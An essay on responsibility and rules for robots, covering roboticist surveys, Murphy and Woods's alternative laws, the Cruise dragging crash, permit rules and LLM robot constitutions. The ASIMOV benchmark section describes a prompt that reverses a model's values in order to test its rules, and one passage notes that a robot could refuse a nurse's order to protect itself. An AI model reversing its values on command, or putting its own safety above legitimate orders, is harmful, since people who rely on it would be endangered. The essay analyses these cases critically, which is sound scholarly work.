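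Many of the roboticists did not want autonomous robots to kill. Averaged over four combat situations, 65% accepted a soldier taking a life within the laws of war, 54% accepted a robot under a soldier's control doing so, and 31% accepted an autonomous robot doing so. Two thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and only 2% would have accepted lower ones.

The shorter paper and the technical report give different figures for how many roboticists thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order it interprets as unethical. The shorter paper reports that 66% agreed or strongly agreed. The technical report's breakdown gives 56% for roboticists (25% strongly agreed and 31% agreed) and 66% for the public. The lower figure is probably right, because it fits the 59% for all respondents much better. On either figure, a majority of roboticists would let a robot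 disobey a commander, which conflicts with any simple rule that the human is always in charge. Nineteen percent strongly disagreed.

### The roboticists who blamed the robot

Holding the autonomous robot responsible, as 40% did, conflicts with the alternative laws and the EPSRC Principles, which make people responsible. Other writers have rejected the idea outright. Van Wynsberghe and Sharkey, for instance, "stand against the notion" that a robot can be responsible for a mishap. Moshkina and Arkin were somewhat surprised that roboticists had placed any blame on robots.

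The survey did not define "responsible". Some respondents may have meant only that the robot caused the death, as a loose tile is responsible for a dent in a car. Others may have meant moral responsibility, accountability, or liability.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged this answer. Its definitions described the autonomous robot as being in control of its own decisions, and respondents had earlier been asked to suppose that robots could act ethically in warfare. Anyone who goes along with this assumes functional morality, and if a robot can make moral decisions, it is not strange to blame it for a bad one.

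Of all 430 respondents, 27% held the autonomous robot very significantly responsible, 41% held it not responsible at all, and only 13% chose "somewhat" or "a little". If everyone had been estimating the same thing, more answers should have fallen in between. It seems more likely that people either understood the question differently or disagreed on principle about whether a machine can be to blame.

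The 40% makes the disagreement with the later proposals look wider than it is. Most of the roboticists said that people were responsible, and a large minority also blamed the robot. The main danger in blaming a robot is that a person may escape blame, but as a group these respondents blamed designers, politicians and commanders *more* when the robot was autonomous. The published percentages don't show whether the respondents who blamed the robot blamed its designer less, which would be a better test.

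### How far the survey's results reach

Moshkina and Arkin acknowledge that their respondents were self-selected. They trust the roboticist sample most, because roboticists all had internet access and the advertisements reached a good part of the field. But roboticists who heard about the survey could still choose not to answer it. Of the people who left it incomplete, 43% stopped at the first questions about where it might be acceptable to use soldiers and robots, and Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the sample has too few of the people who most disliked the idea of lethal robots.

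"Roboticist" was also defined broadly, as anyone who reported some experience of robotics research. A quarter of the group did not claim significant experience with robots, and nearly half were between 21 and 30 years old. The 40% is not a reliable estimate of the share of roboticists in general who blame robots.

The survey's comparisons between versions of the question are more reliable than its exact percentages. The same people answered all three versions, a random half saw them in reverse order, and the order made no significant difference. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that these respondents blamed designers more as control passed from the soldier to the robot.

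The results are harder to apply to civilian robots. An army has a chain of command, so there is always a higher authority to name. Its robots may also be built to kill, in which case the error is killing the wrong person. A grocery company that runs a delivery robot has no military command, and few people would think of blaming politicians if the robot knocked over a pedestrian. The designer or the operating company might get a larger share of the blame, but the survey didn't cover such cases.

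### Shared liability and electronic persons

A later study of roboticists, *Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023), dealt with civilian robots. A philosopher worked for several months each in a British and a French robotics lab and made shorter visits to two labs in Italy. At these labs the philosopher gave a seminar and then handed out a questionnaire. Of the 57 people who completed it, three quarters considered themselves robotics researchers.

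The seminar was about a draft report on robotics that Mady Delvaux had submitted to the European Parliament in 2016. The draft proposed making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", with an obligation to repay any damage they caused. But it also took a view similar to Clarke's, that unless robots become self-aware, Asimov's laws apply to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

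The overwhelming majority of participants opposed electronic personhood. Few explained why, though some found it unnecessary and others thought robots would have to become much more capable first. One participant wanted rules about the responsible designers and owners instead. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the philosopher's talk, which had covered weak points in the draft and may have swayed some of them. Opposition extended beyond these labs, with more than 250 people, including jurists and robotics researchers, signing an open letter against the idea.

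This is consistent with 40% having blamed the robot in 2007. Electronic personhood concerns liability, and a person may think a robot was at fault but still find it absurd to expect the robot to pay.

When asked who is liable for a robot's behaviour, 62% of the participants chose a mix of co-responsibilities, and 15% said that the responsibility was mainly their own. Sharing responsibility is a sensible answer when so many parties are involved with a robot. It is also a comfortable answer because it commits nobody to a particular share, so the pedestrian would still need to find out which company to contact.

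Fleres and colleagues found four attitudes to ethics in the written answers. Some participants saw no real risk in robots that interact socially with people, and therefore no need for ethics. Some valued ethics because it would help users accept robots, some thought it essential to the field, and some thought it was simply the right thing to do. Those who saw little risk often compared robots to trucks, knives or smartphones. Sloman had similarly compared robots to chemical plants but concluded that designers carry serious responsibilities, so likening robots to ordinary machines does not settle how careful their makers should be.

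### Students on who decides and who speaks out

Three other studies questioned students, whose answers can at least show what the next generation of roboticists expects of itself. For *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024) gave 21 first-year doctoral students at the University of Genoa an interactive story about a drone expert at the site of an earthquake. At certain points the students had to say whether they saw an ethical problem and explain it.

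Of the 21 roboticists, 20 objected to a real rescue using drones that still had usability and battery problems. Only four mentioned pressure from the company funding the work.

In a later scene, which 13 of the students reached, the expert offers the rescue's incident commander a drone that can land on water, but admits to having little experience of such landings. Four students saw no ethical problem. Two of them explained that the commander had heard, or should hear, the risks and could then decide. One student who did see a problem still wrote that the decision was the commander's in the end. Another student objected that the commander could not decide well because nobody had tested the drone enough to know the risks.

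That objection is strong, because a designer can only warn about what they know, and here the designer did not know much. If the drone sinks with the rescue half done, the commander made the decision, but the engineers should have done the missing tests. The numbers are tiny, and Battistuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that asking students whether they see an ethical issue prompts them to find one. But it is easy to imagine a company using a page of warnings to shift responsibility to a customer in the same way.

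Some students take a more personal view of responsibility. In *Antisocial Today and Also Always*, a set of interviews with engineering students about healthcare robots, one student said that engineers are responsible for the work they do. Another was more concerned with wider patterns, such as robots that recognize some people's speech poorly because their designers trained them on too few accents. This can happen even if no single engineer was careless.

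Duties for people also depend on engineers' willingness to act on them. Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026), in *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, surveyed 98 master's students in robotics and applied AI at Cranfield University in Britain between 2023 and 2025. Of these students, 60% said they would definitely speak out if they found an ethical problem in a technology they were developing, and another 32% said they probably would. Clarke had asked the professions to improve their codes of ethics, but only 34% of the students had ever read one.

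The students also trusted themselves more than their colleagues. While 79% believed they would follow their profession's code, only 48% thought practising engineers could realistically be expected to follow it at all times. They mentioned profit, pressure from above and managers who decide what gets built. One student expected to do the bare minimum unless the law required more. The lower figure may be a better guide to how the students will behave, since people tend to be more realistic about others than about themselves, and these students had little to lose by promising to speak out.

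People working on responsible robotics are still looking for ways to put such intentions into practice. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2023 seminar of roboticists, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists. According to a summary of the same title from the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, the urgent need was for ways to measure progress, and the medium-term need was for a system for reporting irresponsible incidents. The legal relationship between a robot's agency and responsibility was among the long-term tasks.

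## Murphy and Woods's rule on when a robot may be deployed

Moshkina and Arkin asked roboticists whom they would blame after a robot killed someone by mistake. Two years later, Murphy and Woods proposed a rule that applies earlier, when someone decides whether to deploy the robot.

Murphy works on rescue robots, which have a human operator and often interact with a victim. Woods studies how automation fails and how people cope when it does. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), Murphy explained how their laws came about. Her fieldwork had convinced her that rescue robots moved, communicated and sensed badly, but were limited more by how poorly they suited the people using them. She was irritated to hear graduate students hope that robots that met Asimov's laws would interact perfectly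 with people. One researcher had told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it was avoiding sources of heat.

Then Woods, annoyed by Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, texted Murphy to drop everything and read it. Murphy thought the book unintentionally made a strong case that Asimov would face lawsuits if he manufactured robots. She drafted alternative laws one Saturday morning, and Woods added examples of automation going wrong. Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's, as a literary convention to make a point. Woods thought that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over, and Murphy agreed. The mirroring probably explains why two of the three are still worded as rules for robots.

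| | Asimov's laws | Alternative laws |
|---|---|---|
| First | A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act. | A human may not deploy a robot unless the human–robot work system meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". |
| Second | A robot must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law. | A robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". |
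| Third | A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law. | A robot must have enough "situated autonomy" to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to others and keeps to the first two laws. |

The alternative first law addresses whether anyone should use a robot at all, while the alternative second and third laws require the robot to have particular abilities.

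### The case against Asimov's First Law

Murphy and Woods called the First Law an anachronism because armies were already arming robots. The South Korean government had put videos of robotic border guards on YouTube, and some proposals would have let a military robot fire, without a person's direct permission, at anything that moved. This argument is the weakest part of their case, because a rule may still be good even if people build robots that break it. An opponent of armed robots could cite the same facts as a reason to enforce the rule.

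They also argued that robots could not follow the First Law even if their makers wanted them to, because robots could not infallibly recognise humans, work out what those humans intended or interpret a scene in context. Commercial security systems, for example, still struggled to recognise the face of a person standing in a fixed position. That example is now out of date, since phones unlock by recognising their owner's face and robotaxis routinely detect and track pedestrians. But Murphy and Woods also wrote that a robot can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is really in, and this still holds. In 2023 a robotaxi correctly tracked a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, lost track of her when another car hit her, and then drove off with her underneath it.

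Murphy and Woods objected mainly that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, and better perception would not resolve this objection. They expected that after an accident, people would treat the robot as a device and look for whoever had set it up wrongly or failed to stop it.

### Whom the alternative first law binds

The alternative first law restricts when a robot may be deployed, so it binds whoever decides to deploy it. For the delivery robot, this is the company that sends it out among pedestrians. Murphy and Woods also hold designers and operators responsible for safety, and several of their examples come from universities. A professor who tests a prototype on a public road has the same duty as a company that sells rides.

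The whole human–robot work system has to meet the standard, not just the robot. A delivery robot might brake perfectly in a test hall and still be unfit for the street because one remote operator is watching forty robots, or because nobody has told the staff whom to call after a collision. The manufacturer may not know about either problem.

A duty to meet legal standards is worth stating, even if it seems obvious, because some robot builders have ignored them. Developers of medical robots do extensive research on how their machines sense the pressure of a scalpel, and they analyse how each part could fail and what would follow. But according to Murphy and Woods, builders of mobile robots had a rather infamous record of ignoring regulations. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University team set out on "No Hands Across America", an autonomous drive from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles, without all the permissions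 it needed, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Some research groups had come to prefer asking for forgiveness to asking for permission, and Murphy and Woods worried that this attitude would spread from universities to industry and government.

Murphy and Woods also argued that developers have a practical reason to do more than the law requires, because one accident can end a whole branch of robotics research even if the operators did nothing illegal. They rejected the excuse that an accident was unpredictable. Designers can be almost certain that something will go wrong, even if they don't know what, so they have to build a robot that can handle it. They suggested that developers imagine a group of experts from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, writing about their robot after an accident.

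They asked for these practices in particular:

- Design for safety first, and add the interesting hardware and software afterwards.
- Write a formal safety plan, with checklists for contingencies. These can be short.
- Make the robot do something safe when it loses contact, such as returning home if the signal drops or stopping if GPS fails.
- Fit an event recorder, which helps with debugging as well as with accident investigations.
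- Protect the robot and its network connections against intruders, even during development.
- Train the people involved and appoint safety officers.

Most of these come from aerospace, medicine and chemical manufacturing, where they were already common. Safe behaviour when a robot loses contact is the hardest to specify, because no single action is safe everywhere. Stopping, for example, does no harm on an empty pavement but could on a railway crossing.

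### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

To enforce a rule that requires "the highest legal and professional standards", someone has to judge whether a system meets them, using a published standard, and there has to be a penalty for deploying a robot that fails. Murphy and Woods didn't specify a judge, a published standard or a penalty. The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated under a regulatory system that had some of these.

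In California, a company needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. In August 2023 the commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours, as CalMatters (2023) reported. The city had asked for safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A week after the vote, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The DMV ordered Cruise to halve its fleet of 300.

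So there were judges, but the standard they applied was weak. California did not yet require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to use. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), only encouraged companies to submit safety assessments and did not approve them or comment on them. Companies tended to send general descriptions of their products.

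Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructed the events of the evening of 2 October 2023, mainly from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against her signal. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the Cruise car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles per hour while she was in front of it, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time.

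She was, but then she stopped in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them, and it lost track of her during the impact. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have been just enough to avoid her. The software took about half a second to brake hard, and the car was still doing 18.6 miles per hour when it ran her over.

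The car stopped, but its software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane. It sent a request for guidance to the remote assistance centre in Arizona but started moving about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for a reply. It dragged the woman 20 feet, then detected its wheels slipping and stopped with a tyre on her legs. One of its cameras had a partial view of her legs throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

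Many of the failures were outside the car. The remote staff could see from the video that the car had hit a pedestrian, but there is no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander did, after about two minutes. Cruise's headquarters first classified the collision as "minor", apparently because communication with its contractors broke down. Its staff soon abandoned the company's crisis plan, which they found too laborious. A test of the car alone would have missed these failures, which is the best argument for judging the whole human–robot work system, as Murphy and Woods do.

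The Cruise case raises more doubt about Murphy and Woods's advice on safe default behaviour. Pulling over was meant to be safe, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to do it immediately because the public and the city had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic. An action that reduces one risk can be disastrous when the robot is wrong about its situation.

Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman's reply is close to what Murphy and Woods wrote in 2009. He argues that a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable, and that even if software can't predict where she will land, it can slow its own car when a collision beside it is imminent. Koopman's article was for an IEEE magazine, so it was almost exactly the review that Murphy and Woods had told developers to imagine.

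The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October because, according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, Cruise met with officials the day after the crash and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, but did not tell them about the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The utilities commission suspended Cruise separately.

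Cruise disputes part of this. In the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission, the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, probably over a bad internet connection. The firm could not establish which version the DMV saw. It acknowledged that nobody at the meeting mentioned the dragging, though more than 100 employees had already been told about it. Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

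The federal fines were for dishonesty, not for putting an unready car on the road. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and three years in which prosecutors could revive the case if it broke the agreement (U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Koopman thinks that even the DMV's suspension was arguably more because it felt duped than because of the crash. A regulator that relies on the company for its evidence has good reason to punish concealment severely.

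Besides being fined, Cruise suspended operations on public roads for months, replaced its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce. The woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. The accident did not end the robotaxi industry as a whole.

The case also raises the question of which profession's standards apply. The programmer Dan Luu observed that behaviour the report treats as unconscionable is normal at technology companies, whose culture differs from that of safety-critical engineering. A robotaxi company is both a technology company and a safety-critical engineering business. Under the rule's word "highest", it must presumably meet the stricter standards of safety-critical engineering, but in 2023 no regulator had made Cruise accept that.

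### Permit rules for robotaxis in 2026

California has since made much of Murphy and Woods's advice a condition of getting a permit. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Each stage of testing requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

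The California DMV's rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, require an event recorder covering at least the 30 seconds before a collision, defences against hacking, and a description of what the car will do if its communication link fails. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a robotaxi and must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

The most important addition is a compulsory safety case. It has to cover cybersecurity, day-to-day operations and the artificial intelligence itself, among other things, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to help assess it. Test mileage alone would reveal little about rare accidents. Road deaths are rare enough that, as Koopman notes, people commonly count them per 100 million miles. A car could easily drive 50,000 miles without meeting a pedestrian thrown into its path, and a good safety case would have to cover what the car does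 if that happens.

California therefore has someone to decide whether a car may be deployed, and something closer to a published standard. But the DMV may grant a deployment permit only if the car poses no "unreasonable risk", and Covington points out that the rules never define that term. Much still depends on the judgment of the officials who read the safety case.

Police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. In *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Koopman told ABC7 News that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though counting its violations might be enough to change its behaviour. The DMV has stronger powers to limit a company's fleet, speeds and locations, or to revoke its permit.

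Some of these rules would not have helped the woman in San Francisco, because no remote operator can intervene in a twentieth of a second. The rules also call for manufacturers to describe how a car with a dangerous system failure will move out of the traffic lanes where practicable, which is close to what the Cruise car was attempting. Whether the next car does this safely depends on how hard the DMV questions the manufacturer's safety case.

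Other regulators have adopted the same approach. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited systems for managing safety, monitor their vehicles after deployment, and show that the vehicles drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave the date as January 2027.

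Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This is nearly Asimov's First Law for cars, except that the manufacturer has to produce evidence of compliance, which a regulator can audit. The draft sets no numerical pass mark, so regulators in different countries may reach different conclusions about the same car.

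In July 2026, China was putting a mandatory national standard through its approval process (Huang, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, 2026). The United States supported the UN rules, but they do not automatically change American law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal law also requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. In July, the federal government was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). States have their own rules. Texas, for example, is introducing licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis got in the way of first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

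Existing federal standards apply to a robotaxi's equipment, and a company whose vehicle doesn't meet them needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox obtained the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). In September, Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process. If Tesla needed an exemption, it made the same mistake as the Carnegie Mellon team in 1995, but with a commercial taxi instead of a research car.

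## Murphy and Woods's rule on how robots respond to people

A robot that meets the alternative first law will still work among people who give it orders, ask it questions and get in its way. Asimov's Second Law requires the robot to obey all of them alike. Murphy and Woods's alternative second law instead requires it to respond to people "as appropriate for their roles".

Murphy and Woods objected to the assumption that the person is always the superior and the robot the subordinate, which turns everything a person says into an order. A robot following a fixed route along a hospital corridor has no order to obey when it meets a patient on crutches. They asked whether it is enough for the robot not to hit the patient, or whether it should also say "excuse me" or nod its camera. They suspected that responding well to people may matter more than autonomy, since even a robot that can only follow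 a route will meet people.

### One order from a nurse, a visitor and an intruder

Murphy and Woods's examples imply a procedure, though they did not write it out. The robot identifies the person and their role, then checks whether that role carries the authority to give the order. It then complies, asks for confirmation, refuses or warns, and signals its choice in a way that suits the relationship.

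Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines around a ward in a locked drawer, and three people tell it to open the drawer.

When a nurse asks a hospital robot for a patient's dose, the robot can read the nurse's badge and check the ward's schedule. If the dose is due, the robot opens the drawer and turns it towards the nurse. It doesn't need to speak, because trained teams can coordinate by position and gesture. If the badge belongs to a nurse from another ward, the robot has a reason to query the order. Murphy and Woods suggest the wording "please have your superior confirm your request".

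A visitor asks a robot to give his mother her painkillers early. He means no harm, but he has no authority over the medication drawer, so the robot politely refuses in ordinary speech and offers to call a nurse.

Murphy and Woods would let a robot ignore a hacker completely, and they imagine a police robot warning people that interfering with it may be a violation. If an intruder without a badge approaches the hospital robot at three in the morning, the robot could do either, but it should also alert security, because that is more likely to protect the medicines.

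Under Asimov's Second Law, the robot would open the drawer for all three unless it foresaw someone coming to harm.

Identifying the person is probably the hardest step, because an intruder can steal a badge and a doctor can leave one in a coat. A person's authority also depends on what they order the robot to do. If the visitor shouts "stop" because the robot is about to roll over a child's foot, it should stop, whatever his role. But if it stops for everyone, an intruder can hold it still. Clarke found the same weakness in a robot guard that obeys an order to wait. This hardly matters for a medicine cart, since a stationary cart with a locked drawer does little harm, but it would matter more for a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre. Somebody who knows the hospital therefore has to decide which roles can give which orders.

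### Whether the law is a duty for people

The alternative second law still has the robot as its subject, so on a literal reading, Murphy and Woods moved only part of the way from rules for robots to duties for people.

The 2016 article "Bridging the Ethical Gap" objected that the alternative laws assume a robot able to make moral decisions. According to IEEE Computer Society's summary, it also argued that such decisions are grounded in the interdependence of human and machine. Whether the hospital robot should open the drawer, for example, depends on what the nurse knows about the patient, what the pharmacy has entered in the schedule and what the robot's camera can see. A law addressed to the robot leaves out most of these factors.

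Murphy and Woods can reply that the law binds the people who build the robot. The designer has to provide the capability, and the hospital has to supply the roles. When the robot refuses the visitor, it applies a decision the hospital has already made. Murphy and Woods would also accept the point about interdependence, since they describe robots as part of a web of social relationships.

The reply works for orders that somebody anticipated. It is less convincing if the visitor says the nurse has fainted and a patient needs the inhaler in the drawer. If the hospital has no rule for this, the robot has to weigh the risk that the visitor is lying against the risk to the patient, which comes close to functional morality. The designer and the hospital are still responsible for how the robot chooses, even though they did not decide this case in advance.

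Murphy and Woods could have avoided the objection by writing that nobody may deploy a robot unless it can respond to people as their roles require. But the law would then be a special case of the alternative first law, and they wanted three laws to mirror Asimov's.

### Five conditions for accepting a command

Engineers have built parts of this capability. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, listed five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command:

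1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
5. Permissibility: would doing it violate any principle?

Robots of the time could mostly excuse themselves only for lack of knowledge or ability. The last two conditions are the ones that bear on the alternative second law, and Briggs and Scheutz joined them in one logical rule:

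obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Robot α adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do anything except a reserved set of tasks, which only an administrator can oblige it to do. Every agent is permitted to refuse an action that might harm any agent.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up when told to. Told to walk forward, it accepted the goal and switched on its sonar, which detected no support ahead. It apologised and gave this as its reason for not walking. When the operator repeated the order, the robot used the stored sonar result instead of checking again, and objected that walking was unsafe. The operator then promised to catch it. The robot said "Okay" and walked forward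 at the next order. In other demonstrations, it refused to walk into an obstacle or to obey someone without the right relationship to it.

These were scripted demonstrations, not trials with members of the public, and the programmers had written the explanations by hand for each type of failure. They show that a robot can distinguish being unable to follow an order from the speaker lacking the authority to give it, but also how easily a person can persuade it to obey an order it has refused. Briggs and Scheutz describe no check on whether the operator could catch the robot or intended to, and an intruder could make the same promise.

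IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that the robot had swapped Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because it put its own safety above an order. The rule goes further, because "any agent" includes the robot, so harm to the robot is as good a reason for refusing as harm to a person. If a nurse told such a robot to block a runaway trolley, it could refuse in order to save itself, unless somebody had programmed an exception. Asimov's ranking handles that case better because it puts the order above the robot's own safety.

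A hospital would also need to add to the two roles before using them. A visitor is neither supervisor nor administrator, so under these rules alone the robot would not have to do anything if he shouted "stop".

Researchers also study how a robot should signal its choice. In *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters and review what should guide it. A robot that threatens to call security on the worried son has misjudged his role, even though it was right to keep the drawer shut.

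### The return of written rules

Briggs and Scheutz had to give their robot a logical rule for the edge of a table. A hospital ward has far too many hazards for anyone to write a rule for each. Language models changed this because they can take a rule in ordinary English and apply it to objects its author never mentioned. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall roboticists complaining in 2009 that Asimov's laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" By 2025, an engineer could paste the laws into a language model's prompt.

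A year earlier, Google DeepMind had used such a list, a robot constitution, on real robots. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) wanted robots to gather their own training data in ordinary offices. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, most of them generated by language models. Each robot drove to a promising spot, and one model described the view from its camera. Given that description and the constitution, a language model proposed tasks. Another prompt, which also included the constitution, then had the model check each task and either reject it or assign it to a human operator or one of two automatic programs.

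The constitution has four parts. The first is Asimov's laws with two changes. Ahn and colleagues removed the clause about harm through inaction because their robots could do so little, and they put self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Briggs and Scheutz's table has the same swap. The second part is a set of safety rules that forbid tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment. The third covers the robot's body: it has one arm and may not lift anything heavier than a book. The last part requires the robot to follow the human command, if there is one.

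It contains nothing about roles. Whoever types a command has authority, which is reasonable in a research project where only staff can type one. A hospital would have to add a distinction between nurses and visitors.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 88% were acceptable before the checking step and 93% after it. The check caught only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks. The other 14 had all gone to human operators, who rejected them.

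Ahn and colleagues also set up five scenes containing people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. With no constitution and no check, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. This rose to 70% with the constitution in the first prompt and 83% with it in both prompts, but 5 of the 30 tasks that passed both steps were still unsuitable.

The robots had other protections besides the constitution. They paused if the force on a joint became too high, and each had a physical stop button. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, and at least one person kept every robot in sight unless barriers surrounded the workspace. Ahn and colleagues wrote that some human supervision is necessary because a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The project's safety record therefore reflects the whole human–robot work system, and is little evidence of how well the constitution would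 have worked alone.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test such rules on many more cases than a robot could safely act out. For one part, they gave a model photographs of ordinary homes and offices and had it suggest something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table. An image generator edited the photograph, and the model then wrote situations and instructions for it. The same instruction can be right or wrong depending on the situation. For example, a demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dishes should not. Another part draws on injury reports from American hospitals, and a third contains dilemmas.

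The score is the share of instructions on which the model and human raters reach the same verdict. Sermanet and colleagues compared hundreds of constitutions, most of them written by a language model. To improve a constitution, the model repeatedly looked for a case where a rule gave a bad result and amended the rule. Asimov's First Law, for instance, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model amended it to allow for minimising harm.

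They also ran the test with a prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution if it had one. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
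| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline score of 84.3% is an average of the two conditions. Under the normal prompt, the best of these constitutions added only about four points, and the comparison is uneven. A model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, while a model with one was asked whether the instruction violated it. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the first question is vaguer and puts the model without rules at a disadvantage. On the hospital injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6%, though they raised GPT-4 Turbo's slightly.

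The much larger gain under the reversed prompt also needs careful interpretation. The prompt corrupts the model's values but orders it to respect the constitution, and a real attacker could leave that order out. The test does measure how much of the judgement is written in the rules and how much the model has to supply. "Do not leave the fenced area" still works under the reversal because following it requires no opinion about goodness, whereas "Do what a good person would do" fails because it relies on the model's corrupted values.

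In live tests over video, the system correctly allowed a knife to be used on a banana but not on a hand. Another time, it protected the banana as a fragile item. It also refused to cut an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count this refusal as a moral disagreement rather than a mistake.

A constitution doesn't help when the robot has false information. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver the cake on its back, but the package is actually a bomb. Clarke discussed the same problem thirty years earlier, using the example of poisoned milk. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the motors, but they did not build one, and it would also need reliable camera images.

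### Results from late 2025 and 2026

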